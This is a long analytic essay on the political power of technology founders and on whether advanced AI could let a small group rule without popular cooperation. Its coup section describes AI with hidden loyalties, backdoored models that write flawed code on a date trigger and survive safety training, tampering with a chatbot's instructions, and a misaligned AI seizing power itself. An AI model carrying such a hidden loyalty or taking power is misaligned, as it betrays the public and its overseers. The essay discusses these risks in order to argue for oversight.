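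The groups also seemed reluctant to mention AI. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes Leading the Future's first advertisement, which presented a Texas Republican as a Trump loyalist and never used the term. Their caution made sense, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races, and the swing to the Democrats would have hurt most of these donors' candidates whatever they had said about AI.

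### Shaping the rules

Technology investors say they moved right because they feared regulation. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, a hostile account, quotes Andreessen on a visit to Joe Biden's White House. He and Horowitz decided they were no longer "dealing with rational people" and agreed in the car park to support Trump. Andreessen has said the meeting was about AI.

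The crypto industry got a good return on its 2024 election spending. In February 2025 the securities regulator dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main funders, and in July Congress passed a law that set clear rules for digital tokens designed to stay worth a dollar each. Trump had promised the industry friendlier treatment during the campaign, and his family had a crypto business, so the spending may have had little influence on him.

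The AI industry has done worse in Congress. Much of it wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) considers a congressional ban far less likely since the midterms, but notes that the president can still veto a bill and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that mainly wants Congress not to act can therefore still get much of what it wants after losing an election.

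The companies don't all want the same rules. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026), industry critic Molly White says the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Meta and Google fund other groups. Anthropic's support for regulation may also be self-interested, since a large company can often afford rules that would put a small one out of business. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Sacks still worries about regulatory capture by the top AI companies, in which regulators serve the firms they supervise.

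### Services that the state depends on

Palantir's software combines records that an organisation keeps in separate systems, so that an officer, for example, can see troops, supplies and intelligence on one screen. Its sales to the American government rose by about 30 percent in 2024, Biden's last full year, and by about 55 percent in 2025, to nearly $1.9 billion. In August 2025 the Army merged 75 agreements involving Palantir into one with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. As with the contracts DOGE miscounted, the Army doesn't have to spend the full amount. Immigration and Customs Enforcement is paying Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it find and deport people.

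Thiel's friends in the administration may have helped, but they can't explain most of this growth. Palantir's sales to American companies more than doubled in 2025, and Thiel's politics gave those customers no reason to buy. The company gained access to Army contracts by suing the Army in 2016, while Barack Obama was president, for refusing to consider commercial software, and a court ruled that the Army had broken the law.

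The longer an agency uses Palantir's software, the harder it becomes to switch, because the agency would have to rebuild its systems and retrain its staff. That gives the company a strong position when a contract comes up for renewal. There is no known case of Thiel or Palantir threatening to withhold the software to get a political decision.

Elon Musk has used his control of a technology company to influence a war. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since Russia's 2022 invasion. That year, Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that they could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. He refused because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. That was a defensible reason, but it meant that a private citizen whom neither Ukrainians nor Americans had elected was deciding where Ukraine's army could attack.

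The government and Musk's companies depend on each other, as his quarrel with Trump in June 2025 showed. Trump suggested cancelling the companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, the only American spacecraft then carrying crews to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day. The administration reviewed SpaceX's contracts, and The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had decided they couldn't cancel most of them because the military and NASA needed them.

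### Do Yarvin and Thiel represent their industry?

The best evidence on founders' opinions is a February 2017 survey reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra 2018; journal version 2019). The researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies and dropped 88 from people who were neither American citizens nor residents. The typical respondent was a millionaire who ran a company they had founded, with up to about a hundred employees. The researchers also asked political donors and members of the general public the same questions in the same week.

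Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 8.8 percent had supported Trump. Large majorities wanted higher taxes on top earners and universal health care, even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted unions to have less influence. When the researchers offered four combinations of views, the founders' answers looked like no other group's:

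| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, don't tightly regulate business | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Tax the wealthy and tightly regulate business | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |
| Tightly regulate business, don't tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Broockman and colleagues tested whether founders dislike regulation because it costs them money. They asked half of the founders and half of a general public sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares at busy times, and asked the rest whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 percent approved of Uber's practice and 96 percent approved of the florists'. Most of the general public thought the florists' practice was unfair. The founders seem to believe in flexible prices as a principle, although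 they have little reason to question a principle that also benefits them financially.

Thiel's 2009 essay doesn't describe the founders' views well. Only 23.5 percent of them agreed that they would like a society where government provided nothing except defence and police, compared with 62.5 percent of Republicans in the general public. Malhotra calls the founders' position "liberal-tarianism" in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* on Crooked Timber. They agree with Thiel about regulators but not about the welfare state, which he named as one reason capitalism and democracy had become incompatible.

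Only 16 percent of those contacted replied to the survey, which is nearly ten years old and covered founders of small and mid-sized firms much better than billionaires. Its main questions were about policies, not whether voters should choose the government. No comparable survey of founders seems to have appeared since.

Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied the 100 richest people in technology more directly, using automated analysis of their public writing. They found that this group believed more strongly in merit than ordinary American Twitter users did and had a contradictory attitude to democracy. But the group's tweets and foundation websites are partly advertising, so they are weaker evidence than an anonymous survey.

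Donations suggest that the industry's leaders have since moved right and most other people in it haven't. Fortune (2025) describes executives, founders and investors turning to the Republicans over regulation, taxes and hostility to billionaires, while many workers remain liberal. Employees of Meta, Google's parent company and Apple overwhelmingly backed Democrats in 2024, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that about 80 percent of the communications and electronics sector's donations went to Democrats. The estimate probably counts Musk in another sector, because a donor that large would be hard to fit into the remaining 20 percent.

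Riccardi (2025) reports in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that almost 7 in 10 Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump. Before the 2024 election, The New York Review of Books described Trumpism as still a minority tendency among the industry's rich. That minority may have grown since, but for an investor, wanting lighter AI rules and a president who will sign them is very different from wanting a monarch. The share of government posts held by Thiel's associates is much larger than the share of the industry that agrees with him.

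### The case that technology has oligarchs

A small group can be powerful without being typical. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review, the Georgetown law professor Cohen argues that a few founders have a kind of power that ordinary business leaders lack. Cohen starts from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's definition of oligarchs as people who use extreme wealth politically to protect that wealth and their position. In a democracy, such people normally give up private force and rely on courts and police to protect their property.

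Cohen thinks two developments have made technology founders less willing to accept that arrangement. One is their control over their own companies. Shareholders in a public company usually get a say in how it is run, but many technology firms issue a second class of shares with extra votes. If a founder's 10 shares carry ten votes each and the other 90 shares carry one each, the founder has 100 votes against everyone else's 90. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in roughly this way, and Palantir's three founders have a special class of shares that guarantees them 49.99 percent of the votes. Because fines fall on the company and the board can't dismiss the founder, regulators have very little influence over the person who makes the decisions.

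Technology companies also now run services that millions or billions of people can't avoid. They store governments' files, host public debate and direct the movement of goods. In 2012, Google and other sites that opposed a copyright bill asked their visitors to contact Congress about it, and support for the bill collapsed.

Cohen then distinguishes ordinary industries, which want friendly regulators and will eventually accept a settlement with them, from oligarchs, who want to rebuild the state's institutions. Cohen's examples of this rebuilding are DOGE and "decentralised finance", which moves lending and trading from banks to software. Oligarchs don't want a weak state, because the state is one of their best customers. This explains how Thiel could write in 2009 that he wanted to escape politics and yet chair a company that earns much of its revenue from governments.

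The argument about shares is weaker than the argument about services. Jeff Bezos now owns less than a tenth of Amazon, and Cohen concedes that some dominant firms don't have dual-class shares. The structure is also not new. The Ford family has kept 40 percent of the votes at Ford with a small fraction of its shares since 1956. Tesla has only one class of share, so its investors could have restrained Musk, but in November 2025 they voted by about three to one to give him a new pay package worth up to $1 trillion.

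### The case that this is ordinary lobbying

On the opposing view, technology companies seek political influence as railways, banks and oil companies did before them, and they are too divided to be a ruling class, which would presumably agree on whom to elect. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in the same primary. Michael Bloomberg, who made his money selling data terminals to banks, spent $116 million helping Democrats in 2026, the same amount that Andreessen and Horowitz gave, mainly to Republicans.

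The donors also seem to be afraid of politicians. When Leading the Future hired a Democratic strategist, a person close to Trump called it "a slap in the face". The group's first advertisements soon promoted a Trump loyalist and attacked a Democrat. After the midterms, Democrats gained the power to summon the donors to testify. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

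Courts have ruled against these companies too. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, though a year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's earlier pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, because the directors who approved it were too close to him. But Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas, Delaware loosened its company law in 2025 to keep other firms from following, and its Supreme Court restored the package that December. A founder who can move his company has an advantage over the government judging him, as SpaceX does over the towns and states that compete for it.

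This reading fits the evidence on elections better than Cohen's does. Musk and the crypto industry both lost the contests they spent the most on in 2026, and most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in close races that November also lost. The reading fits the evidence on services much less well, because losing elections doesn't reduce the military's need for Starlink.

### Evidence that would separate them

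Cohen distinguishes ordinary industries, which eventually accept limits that a legislature imposes, from oligarchs, who don't. One way to test whether AI companies are oligarchs is to see how they respond when Congress passes a binding law over their objections. Hashim expects Congress to pass such a law early in 2027, and thinks the companies will soften their opposition because they are already preparing for a Democratic president. If they bargained over the details and then complied, that would look like ordinary lobbying. Cohen's case would be much stronger if they ignored the law or used their own products to turn the public against its supporters.

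Another sign is political spending that makes no business sense. A company lobbies to earn more for its shareholders, so a founder who keeps spending on politics while it damages the company wants something else. Tesla sold fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, and Musk's politics had put off many of its customers, especially in Europe. He still spent far more on the next election than he had on the last.

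Researchers could also study whether founders who disagree about AI unite to protect their fortunes, as Winters's theory predicts. The California tax on billionaires is a good test case, because rivals who funded opposite sides in Manhattan have the same reason to want it defeated.

The most direct evidence of how much power these firms have would come from a government trying to replace them. If the Army could replace Palantir, or NASA could replace SpaceX, within a year or two and at a tolerable price, then they are only large contractors with good connections. In 2025 the administration looked into doing without SpaceX and found that it couldn't. Amazon and Blue Origin are building rival satellites and rockets, so the government may have a real alternative in a few years, though both companies were founded by another billionaire, Jeff Bezos.

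## Could advanced AI let a few people rule without the rest?

When Trump's administration looked for a way to drop SpaceX in 2025, it found that it needed the company too much to do so. Every government depends in a similar way on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can limit what it does by refusing to cooperate. AI advanced enough to do most of the work that now needs people, including administrative and military work, could end that dependence. Some researchers therefore worry that a small group could one day rule a country against the wishes of nearly everyone in it.

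### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing German official, seized Berlin with the help of rebel troops. The elected government fled because most army commanders wouldn't fight the rebels. But Kapp couldn't govern, because senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

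Refusing an order is less likely to stop a government that can find someone else to carry it out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing and later went to prison. Other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

*Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a coup as a coordination problem. Each officer has to guess which side the others will join, so a plotter has to persuade many people at once. AI agents that obeyed orders would remove that obstacle.

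In 2003, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists made the idea more exact with selectorate theory, which assumes that rulers want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, such as all registered voters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs, which might be half the voters in a democracy or a few hundred officers and party bosses in a dictatorship.

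Suppose a water system would cost $500 million a year and be worth $100 a year to each of a country's 20 million people. A ruler can please supporters by building it or by giving each of them $100 a year. Building it is cheaper only if the ruler needs more than 5 million supporters. A ruler who needs only a million can pay them $100 million a year instead, even though the system would be worth $2 billion a year to the country.

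The theory also gives a price for loyalty. Let S be the size of the selectorate and R the revenue that a ruler can share out. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, where each member's share would be R/W. Defecting is therefore worth (W/S) × (R/W) = R/S on average, and the ruler must pay each supporter slightly more than that. The whole coalition costs about R × W/S. With R at $10 billion and S at 10 million:

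| Supporters needed (W) | Cost of $100 for each | Cheaper than the water system? | Cost of the coalition's loyalty | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | $600 million | No | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 million | $100 million | Yes | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| 10,000 | $1 million | Yes | $10 million | $9.99 billion |

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would move a country down this table. The model is crude, since real rulers also have convictions and make mistakes. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of small coalitions often have power of their own, so a ruler can't discard them this easily. Her objection is a good one for past dictatorships, but a general whose regiments are machines might command them only as long as the ruler allows. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the fallen autocrats in Milan Svolik's study, so a ruler who needed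 very few insiders would be much safer.

### A coup with few conspirators

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, names three conditions that would make it easier for a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company to seize power.

The most obvious way advanced AI could let a few people rule without the rest is by being loyal only to them. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. If an army replaced them with machines that obeyed whoever was in command, that protection would disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about dictators, and adds that insiders or hackers might take over someone else's automated army.

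A system could also have a hidden loyalty, seeming to serve everyone while secretly favouring one person. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that something like this is technically possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Real attempts to tamper with a model have been clumsier. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without permission. Users noticed at once, but they probably wouldn't notice a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances.

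The remaining condition is exclusive access to the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of an unreleased model. Without oversight, they could start using it to gather power before anyone outside knew what it could do.

In December 2025, an interviewer for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours put two common objections to Rose Hadshar, one of the three Forethought researchers. The first was that existing checks and balances might prevent a coup, and the second was that the worry might depend on extreme assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The objection about speed is strongest against exclusive access, which is dangerous only if one group gets far ahead. Rivals have usually caught up with the best model within months, though that could change if AI greatly speeds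 up AI research. A government could put loyal AI in its army without such a lead, because it would buy the AI openly.

Ruling without the rest requires machines that can replace soldiers. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but people still supply and repair them and hold the ground. But a plotter might not need to replace the whole army, since many coups have succeeded with a few thousand troops while the rest stayed in their barracks.

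A reader commenting on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and would have few people who could check what it was doing. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but people have kept attempting coups even though about half of all attempts since 1950 have failed.

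### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that most people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. They think governments and economies serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because governments and firms need people's work. The need for work is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of the US economy.

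In their account, firms replace staff with AI because competitors do, and governments automate their armies and offices because rival countries do. Tax revenue then comes mainly from AI profits instead of wages. AI drafts laws, advises ministers, and helps police predict and stop protests. Elections continue, but the winners rely on systems nobody fully understands. Companies that profit from the change also spend money to oppose limits on it.

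Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably, with little crime and good services, but can no longer change how society works. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this.

Several papers from 2026 question the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Societies do sometimes interrupt a technology, as many did with nuclear power, and people who are losing their jobs might vote for limits while their votes still count. There is no sign of an interruption yet. Cummings (2026), in *AI and power*, notes that OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical solutions on a single night that October. (Dominic Cummings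 was once chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson.)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself prove that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone predicting one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. That is a fair demand, and Kulveit and colleagues answer the second part by arguing that strikes, protests and refusals to obey only work while somebody needs the people involved.

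*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a kind of corporation through which AI agents would act. To the objection that such corporations would slowly take over the economy, it replies that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, that governments can redistribute them, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. This reply is reasonable as long as politics still works, but whether it would is the point in dispute.

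Voters also might not choose the remedy that would help them most. Economic theory predicts that workers who lose out to machines will support parties that promise redistribution, but many vote for right-wing populists instead. *What is Work For?* (2026) tries to explain this by looking at what work gives people besides money. If people mainly want their jobs back, promising them a guaranteed income may not win their votes.

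### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy with countries that live off oil. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax, but one that lives off oil has less reason to build them. AI could put every government in the oil state's position.

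But oil states differ a great deal. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

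Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. When Oman's sultan began spending on public services, he didn't need his people's taxes, but he was fighting a Marxist rebellion in the south and had a strong reason to win them over. Oman's example is less reassuring than it looks, because a ruler with an automated army would have less to fear from a rebellion.

Norway is a better precedent. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that rules for sharing AI's gains should be in place before the gains arrive.

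*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, makes the same argument about timing. It weakens its case by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The tax also has a drawback, because a government that relied on it would have the same incentives as an oil state unless the money went straight to citizens.

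Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. When the state ran short of money in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half. He became very unpopular and abandoned his campaign for re-election two years later. The payment was easy to cut, but voters could punish the governor for cutting it.

Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine's theory predicts that governments would spend less on schools and other services if the corporate share started to approach those levels, which makes that share a useful warning sign. In the United States, income and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

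Pensioners are the best evidence against the theory. Most have stopped working, and governments don't need them as soldiers, yet Social Security and Medicare, the main American programmes for older people, take about a third of the federal budget. Older people vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid of losing their votes. So elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners are a minority in a society that still runs on human work, and if a president ignored an election result, officials, soldiers and striking workers could still stop him. Nobody knows whether elections would still constrain leaders if AI could replace those people too.

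### Yarvin's ruler without enemies

Yarvin wanted a ruler who needed nobody's approval, and he treated this as a safeguard. He thought dictators were violent because their hold on power was weak, a condition he called "insecure primary title" in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. By his reasoning, a ruler whose enemies had no chance of winning would have no reason to hurt anyone.

The milder future that Kulveit and colleagues fear resembles what Yarvin promised his residents, with safe streets, good services and no say in government. Yarvin and these researchers agree that a ruler who doesn't need the population can ignore it. Yarvin expects such a ruler to leave people in peace, while the researchers expect the ruler to stop caring what happens to them.

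Fear does make dictators more violent, so Yarvin is partly right. But King Leopold II's rule over both Belgium and the Congo is strong evidence against the rest of his claim. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within about a week parliament gave it to all men over 25, with extra votes for richer and better-educated men. In the same years Leopold owned the Congo, where villagers had no vote and no practical way to stop his soldiers. They were little threat to his rule, and his agents treated them far more cruelly than he ever treated Belgians.

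Leopold's rule is also a problem for Drago and Laine's argument. He badly needed Congolese labour to collect rubber, but this didn't protect the labourers because soldiers could force them to work. A ruler's need for workers seems to protect them only when they can refuse to work.

Yarvin's other protection against a bad ruler was the cryptographic command lock, which lets shareholders switch off a rebel executive's weapons. AI would remove one weakness of the lock, because machines presumably wouldn't resent guarding strangers' profits as human soldiers might. But the lock only controls whether a weapon works, and an AI soldier would also decide how to use it, so whoever trained the soldier could matter more than whoever held the lock's codes. If the trainers had given it a hidden loyalty to the old executive, the shareholders could authorise a new executive and still lose control.

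A perfect lock would protect the shareholders and their board. The residents' only protection would still be the money the state lost when they left. Someone with no job and no property could pay almost nothing, so the state would be better off without them, and no other for-profit state would want them. People who owned land or shares would still be worth attracting, so in a highly automated Patchwork the right to leave would mostly protect the rich.

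### Who controls the AI companies?

Anyone who relied on AI soldiers and officials would also depend on the companies that make them. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The paper treats this concentration as a technical danger, because a fault at one supplier could affect many firms at once, but it also means there are few companies to watch or take control of.

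Employees have sometimes restrained these companies. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. A company that needs fewer engineers will have less reason to listen to them.

Shareholders are often a weak check too. SpaceX, which also develops AI, went public in 2026, valued at $1.77 trillion. Musk holds about 42 percent of the rights to its profits but more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

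Anthropic's plan for its own share sale divides control among more people. Its seven founders will jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

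Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to act through the directors it appoints, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trust's power also exempts the company from some stock exchange rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, a structure companies once adopted to resist hostile takeovers.

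This arrangement is better than control by one person, and it would stop a rich buyer from acquiring the company, but it gives outsiders no vote. It would help against the secret misuse described in *AI Behind Closed Doors* only if the trustees found out in time and the staff obeyed the new directors. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and did so, but he was reinstated within days.

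Such guardians have a poor record at other companies. Fortune (2026), describing a paper by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his student Idan Reiter, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever let a guardian of their mission overrule investors. Anthropic is one. Of the other two, one "ended in spectacular failure" and the other has already "melted down once". These cases are a reason for caution, but there are too few to support a forecast.

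### Outside checks

The historian Jill Lepore told the journalist Chris Hedges in 2026 that a few men who run huge corporations would like to replace democratic states with their own rule, and she called for public oversight of AI companies. The evidence on founders' opinions and political spending doesn't support a claim that broad. But oversight is still sensible, because a company can give its leaders dangerous power before any of them wants to misuse it.

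Some oversight has begun inside the AI laboratories. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, and it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These outsiders could notice a model's hidden loyalty or an executive's unusual use of an unreleased model, if their work covers it. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners answer to the government and have legal powers over the bank, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

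The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is also fairly weak. On 3 December the White House said that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls would follow in January. Even if carried out, these steps would not limit what a president may do with AI, although a head of state is one of the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most.

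Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts military systems, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research also covers the testing of models inside laboratories. If they are right, the law would be weakest where a few people are most likely to have exclusive access to advanced AI.

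On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which the G20 group of large economies would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI. That would rule out a takeover by AI itself, but not rule by a dictator with a perfectly obedient army of machines, because a human would still be in control. To rule that out too, Burnham would need to specify how many people must agree and who can remove them.

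### Could public control make things worse?

Thiel fears that rules for AI would lead to a world government. A milder worry is that a national government strong enough to control every AI company could use their systems for itself. Drago and Laine note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at most work. Such a programme might be more secure than private laboratories, but it would also give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

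Cummings expects existing governments' attempts to regulate AI will probably do more harm than good. He is more cautious in City Journal, where he says it is very hard to know in advance what a new technology will centralise. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid schemes that can't be undone, but the effects of leaving the companies alone are just as uncertain.

A dispute in early 2026 showed why companies' independence from the government can be useful. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic had acted somewhat like a soldier who refuses an order, but nobody had elected it to decide how the country defends itself, and the government could turn to another supplier.

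Public control of AI can be divided among several offices. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Qureshi summarises, Hadshar suggested giving several branches of government the best AI, so that a legislature or a court could check an executive that uses it. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that democracies should use AI in ways that spread power instead of concentrating it. Some of the strongest systems could help people make weapons if they were widely available, but sharing them among a few public bodies would add little to that risk.

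*Extreme power concentration* suggests requiring several people to authorise important actions, and building AI that follows the law, not just its operator's orders. The United States requires two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile. That rule stops a rogue officer but doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch alone. A rule for AI armies would have to bind the commander in chief as well.

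Law-following AI would help most against crude abuses, such as an order to arrest the opposition or cancel an election. It would help less where the law is in dispute. In 2025, one court ruled against Musk's dismantling of the foreign aid agency, and a higher court suspended the ruling. An AI official told to obey the law would have had to choose between the courts or wait while the agency lost staff.

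Hadshar's proposal is the easiest to start on, because Congress could pay for its own AI systems and the experts to run them without anyone else's permission. It once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year.
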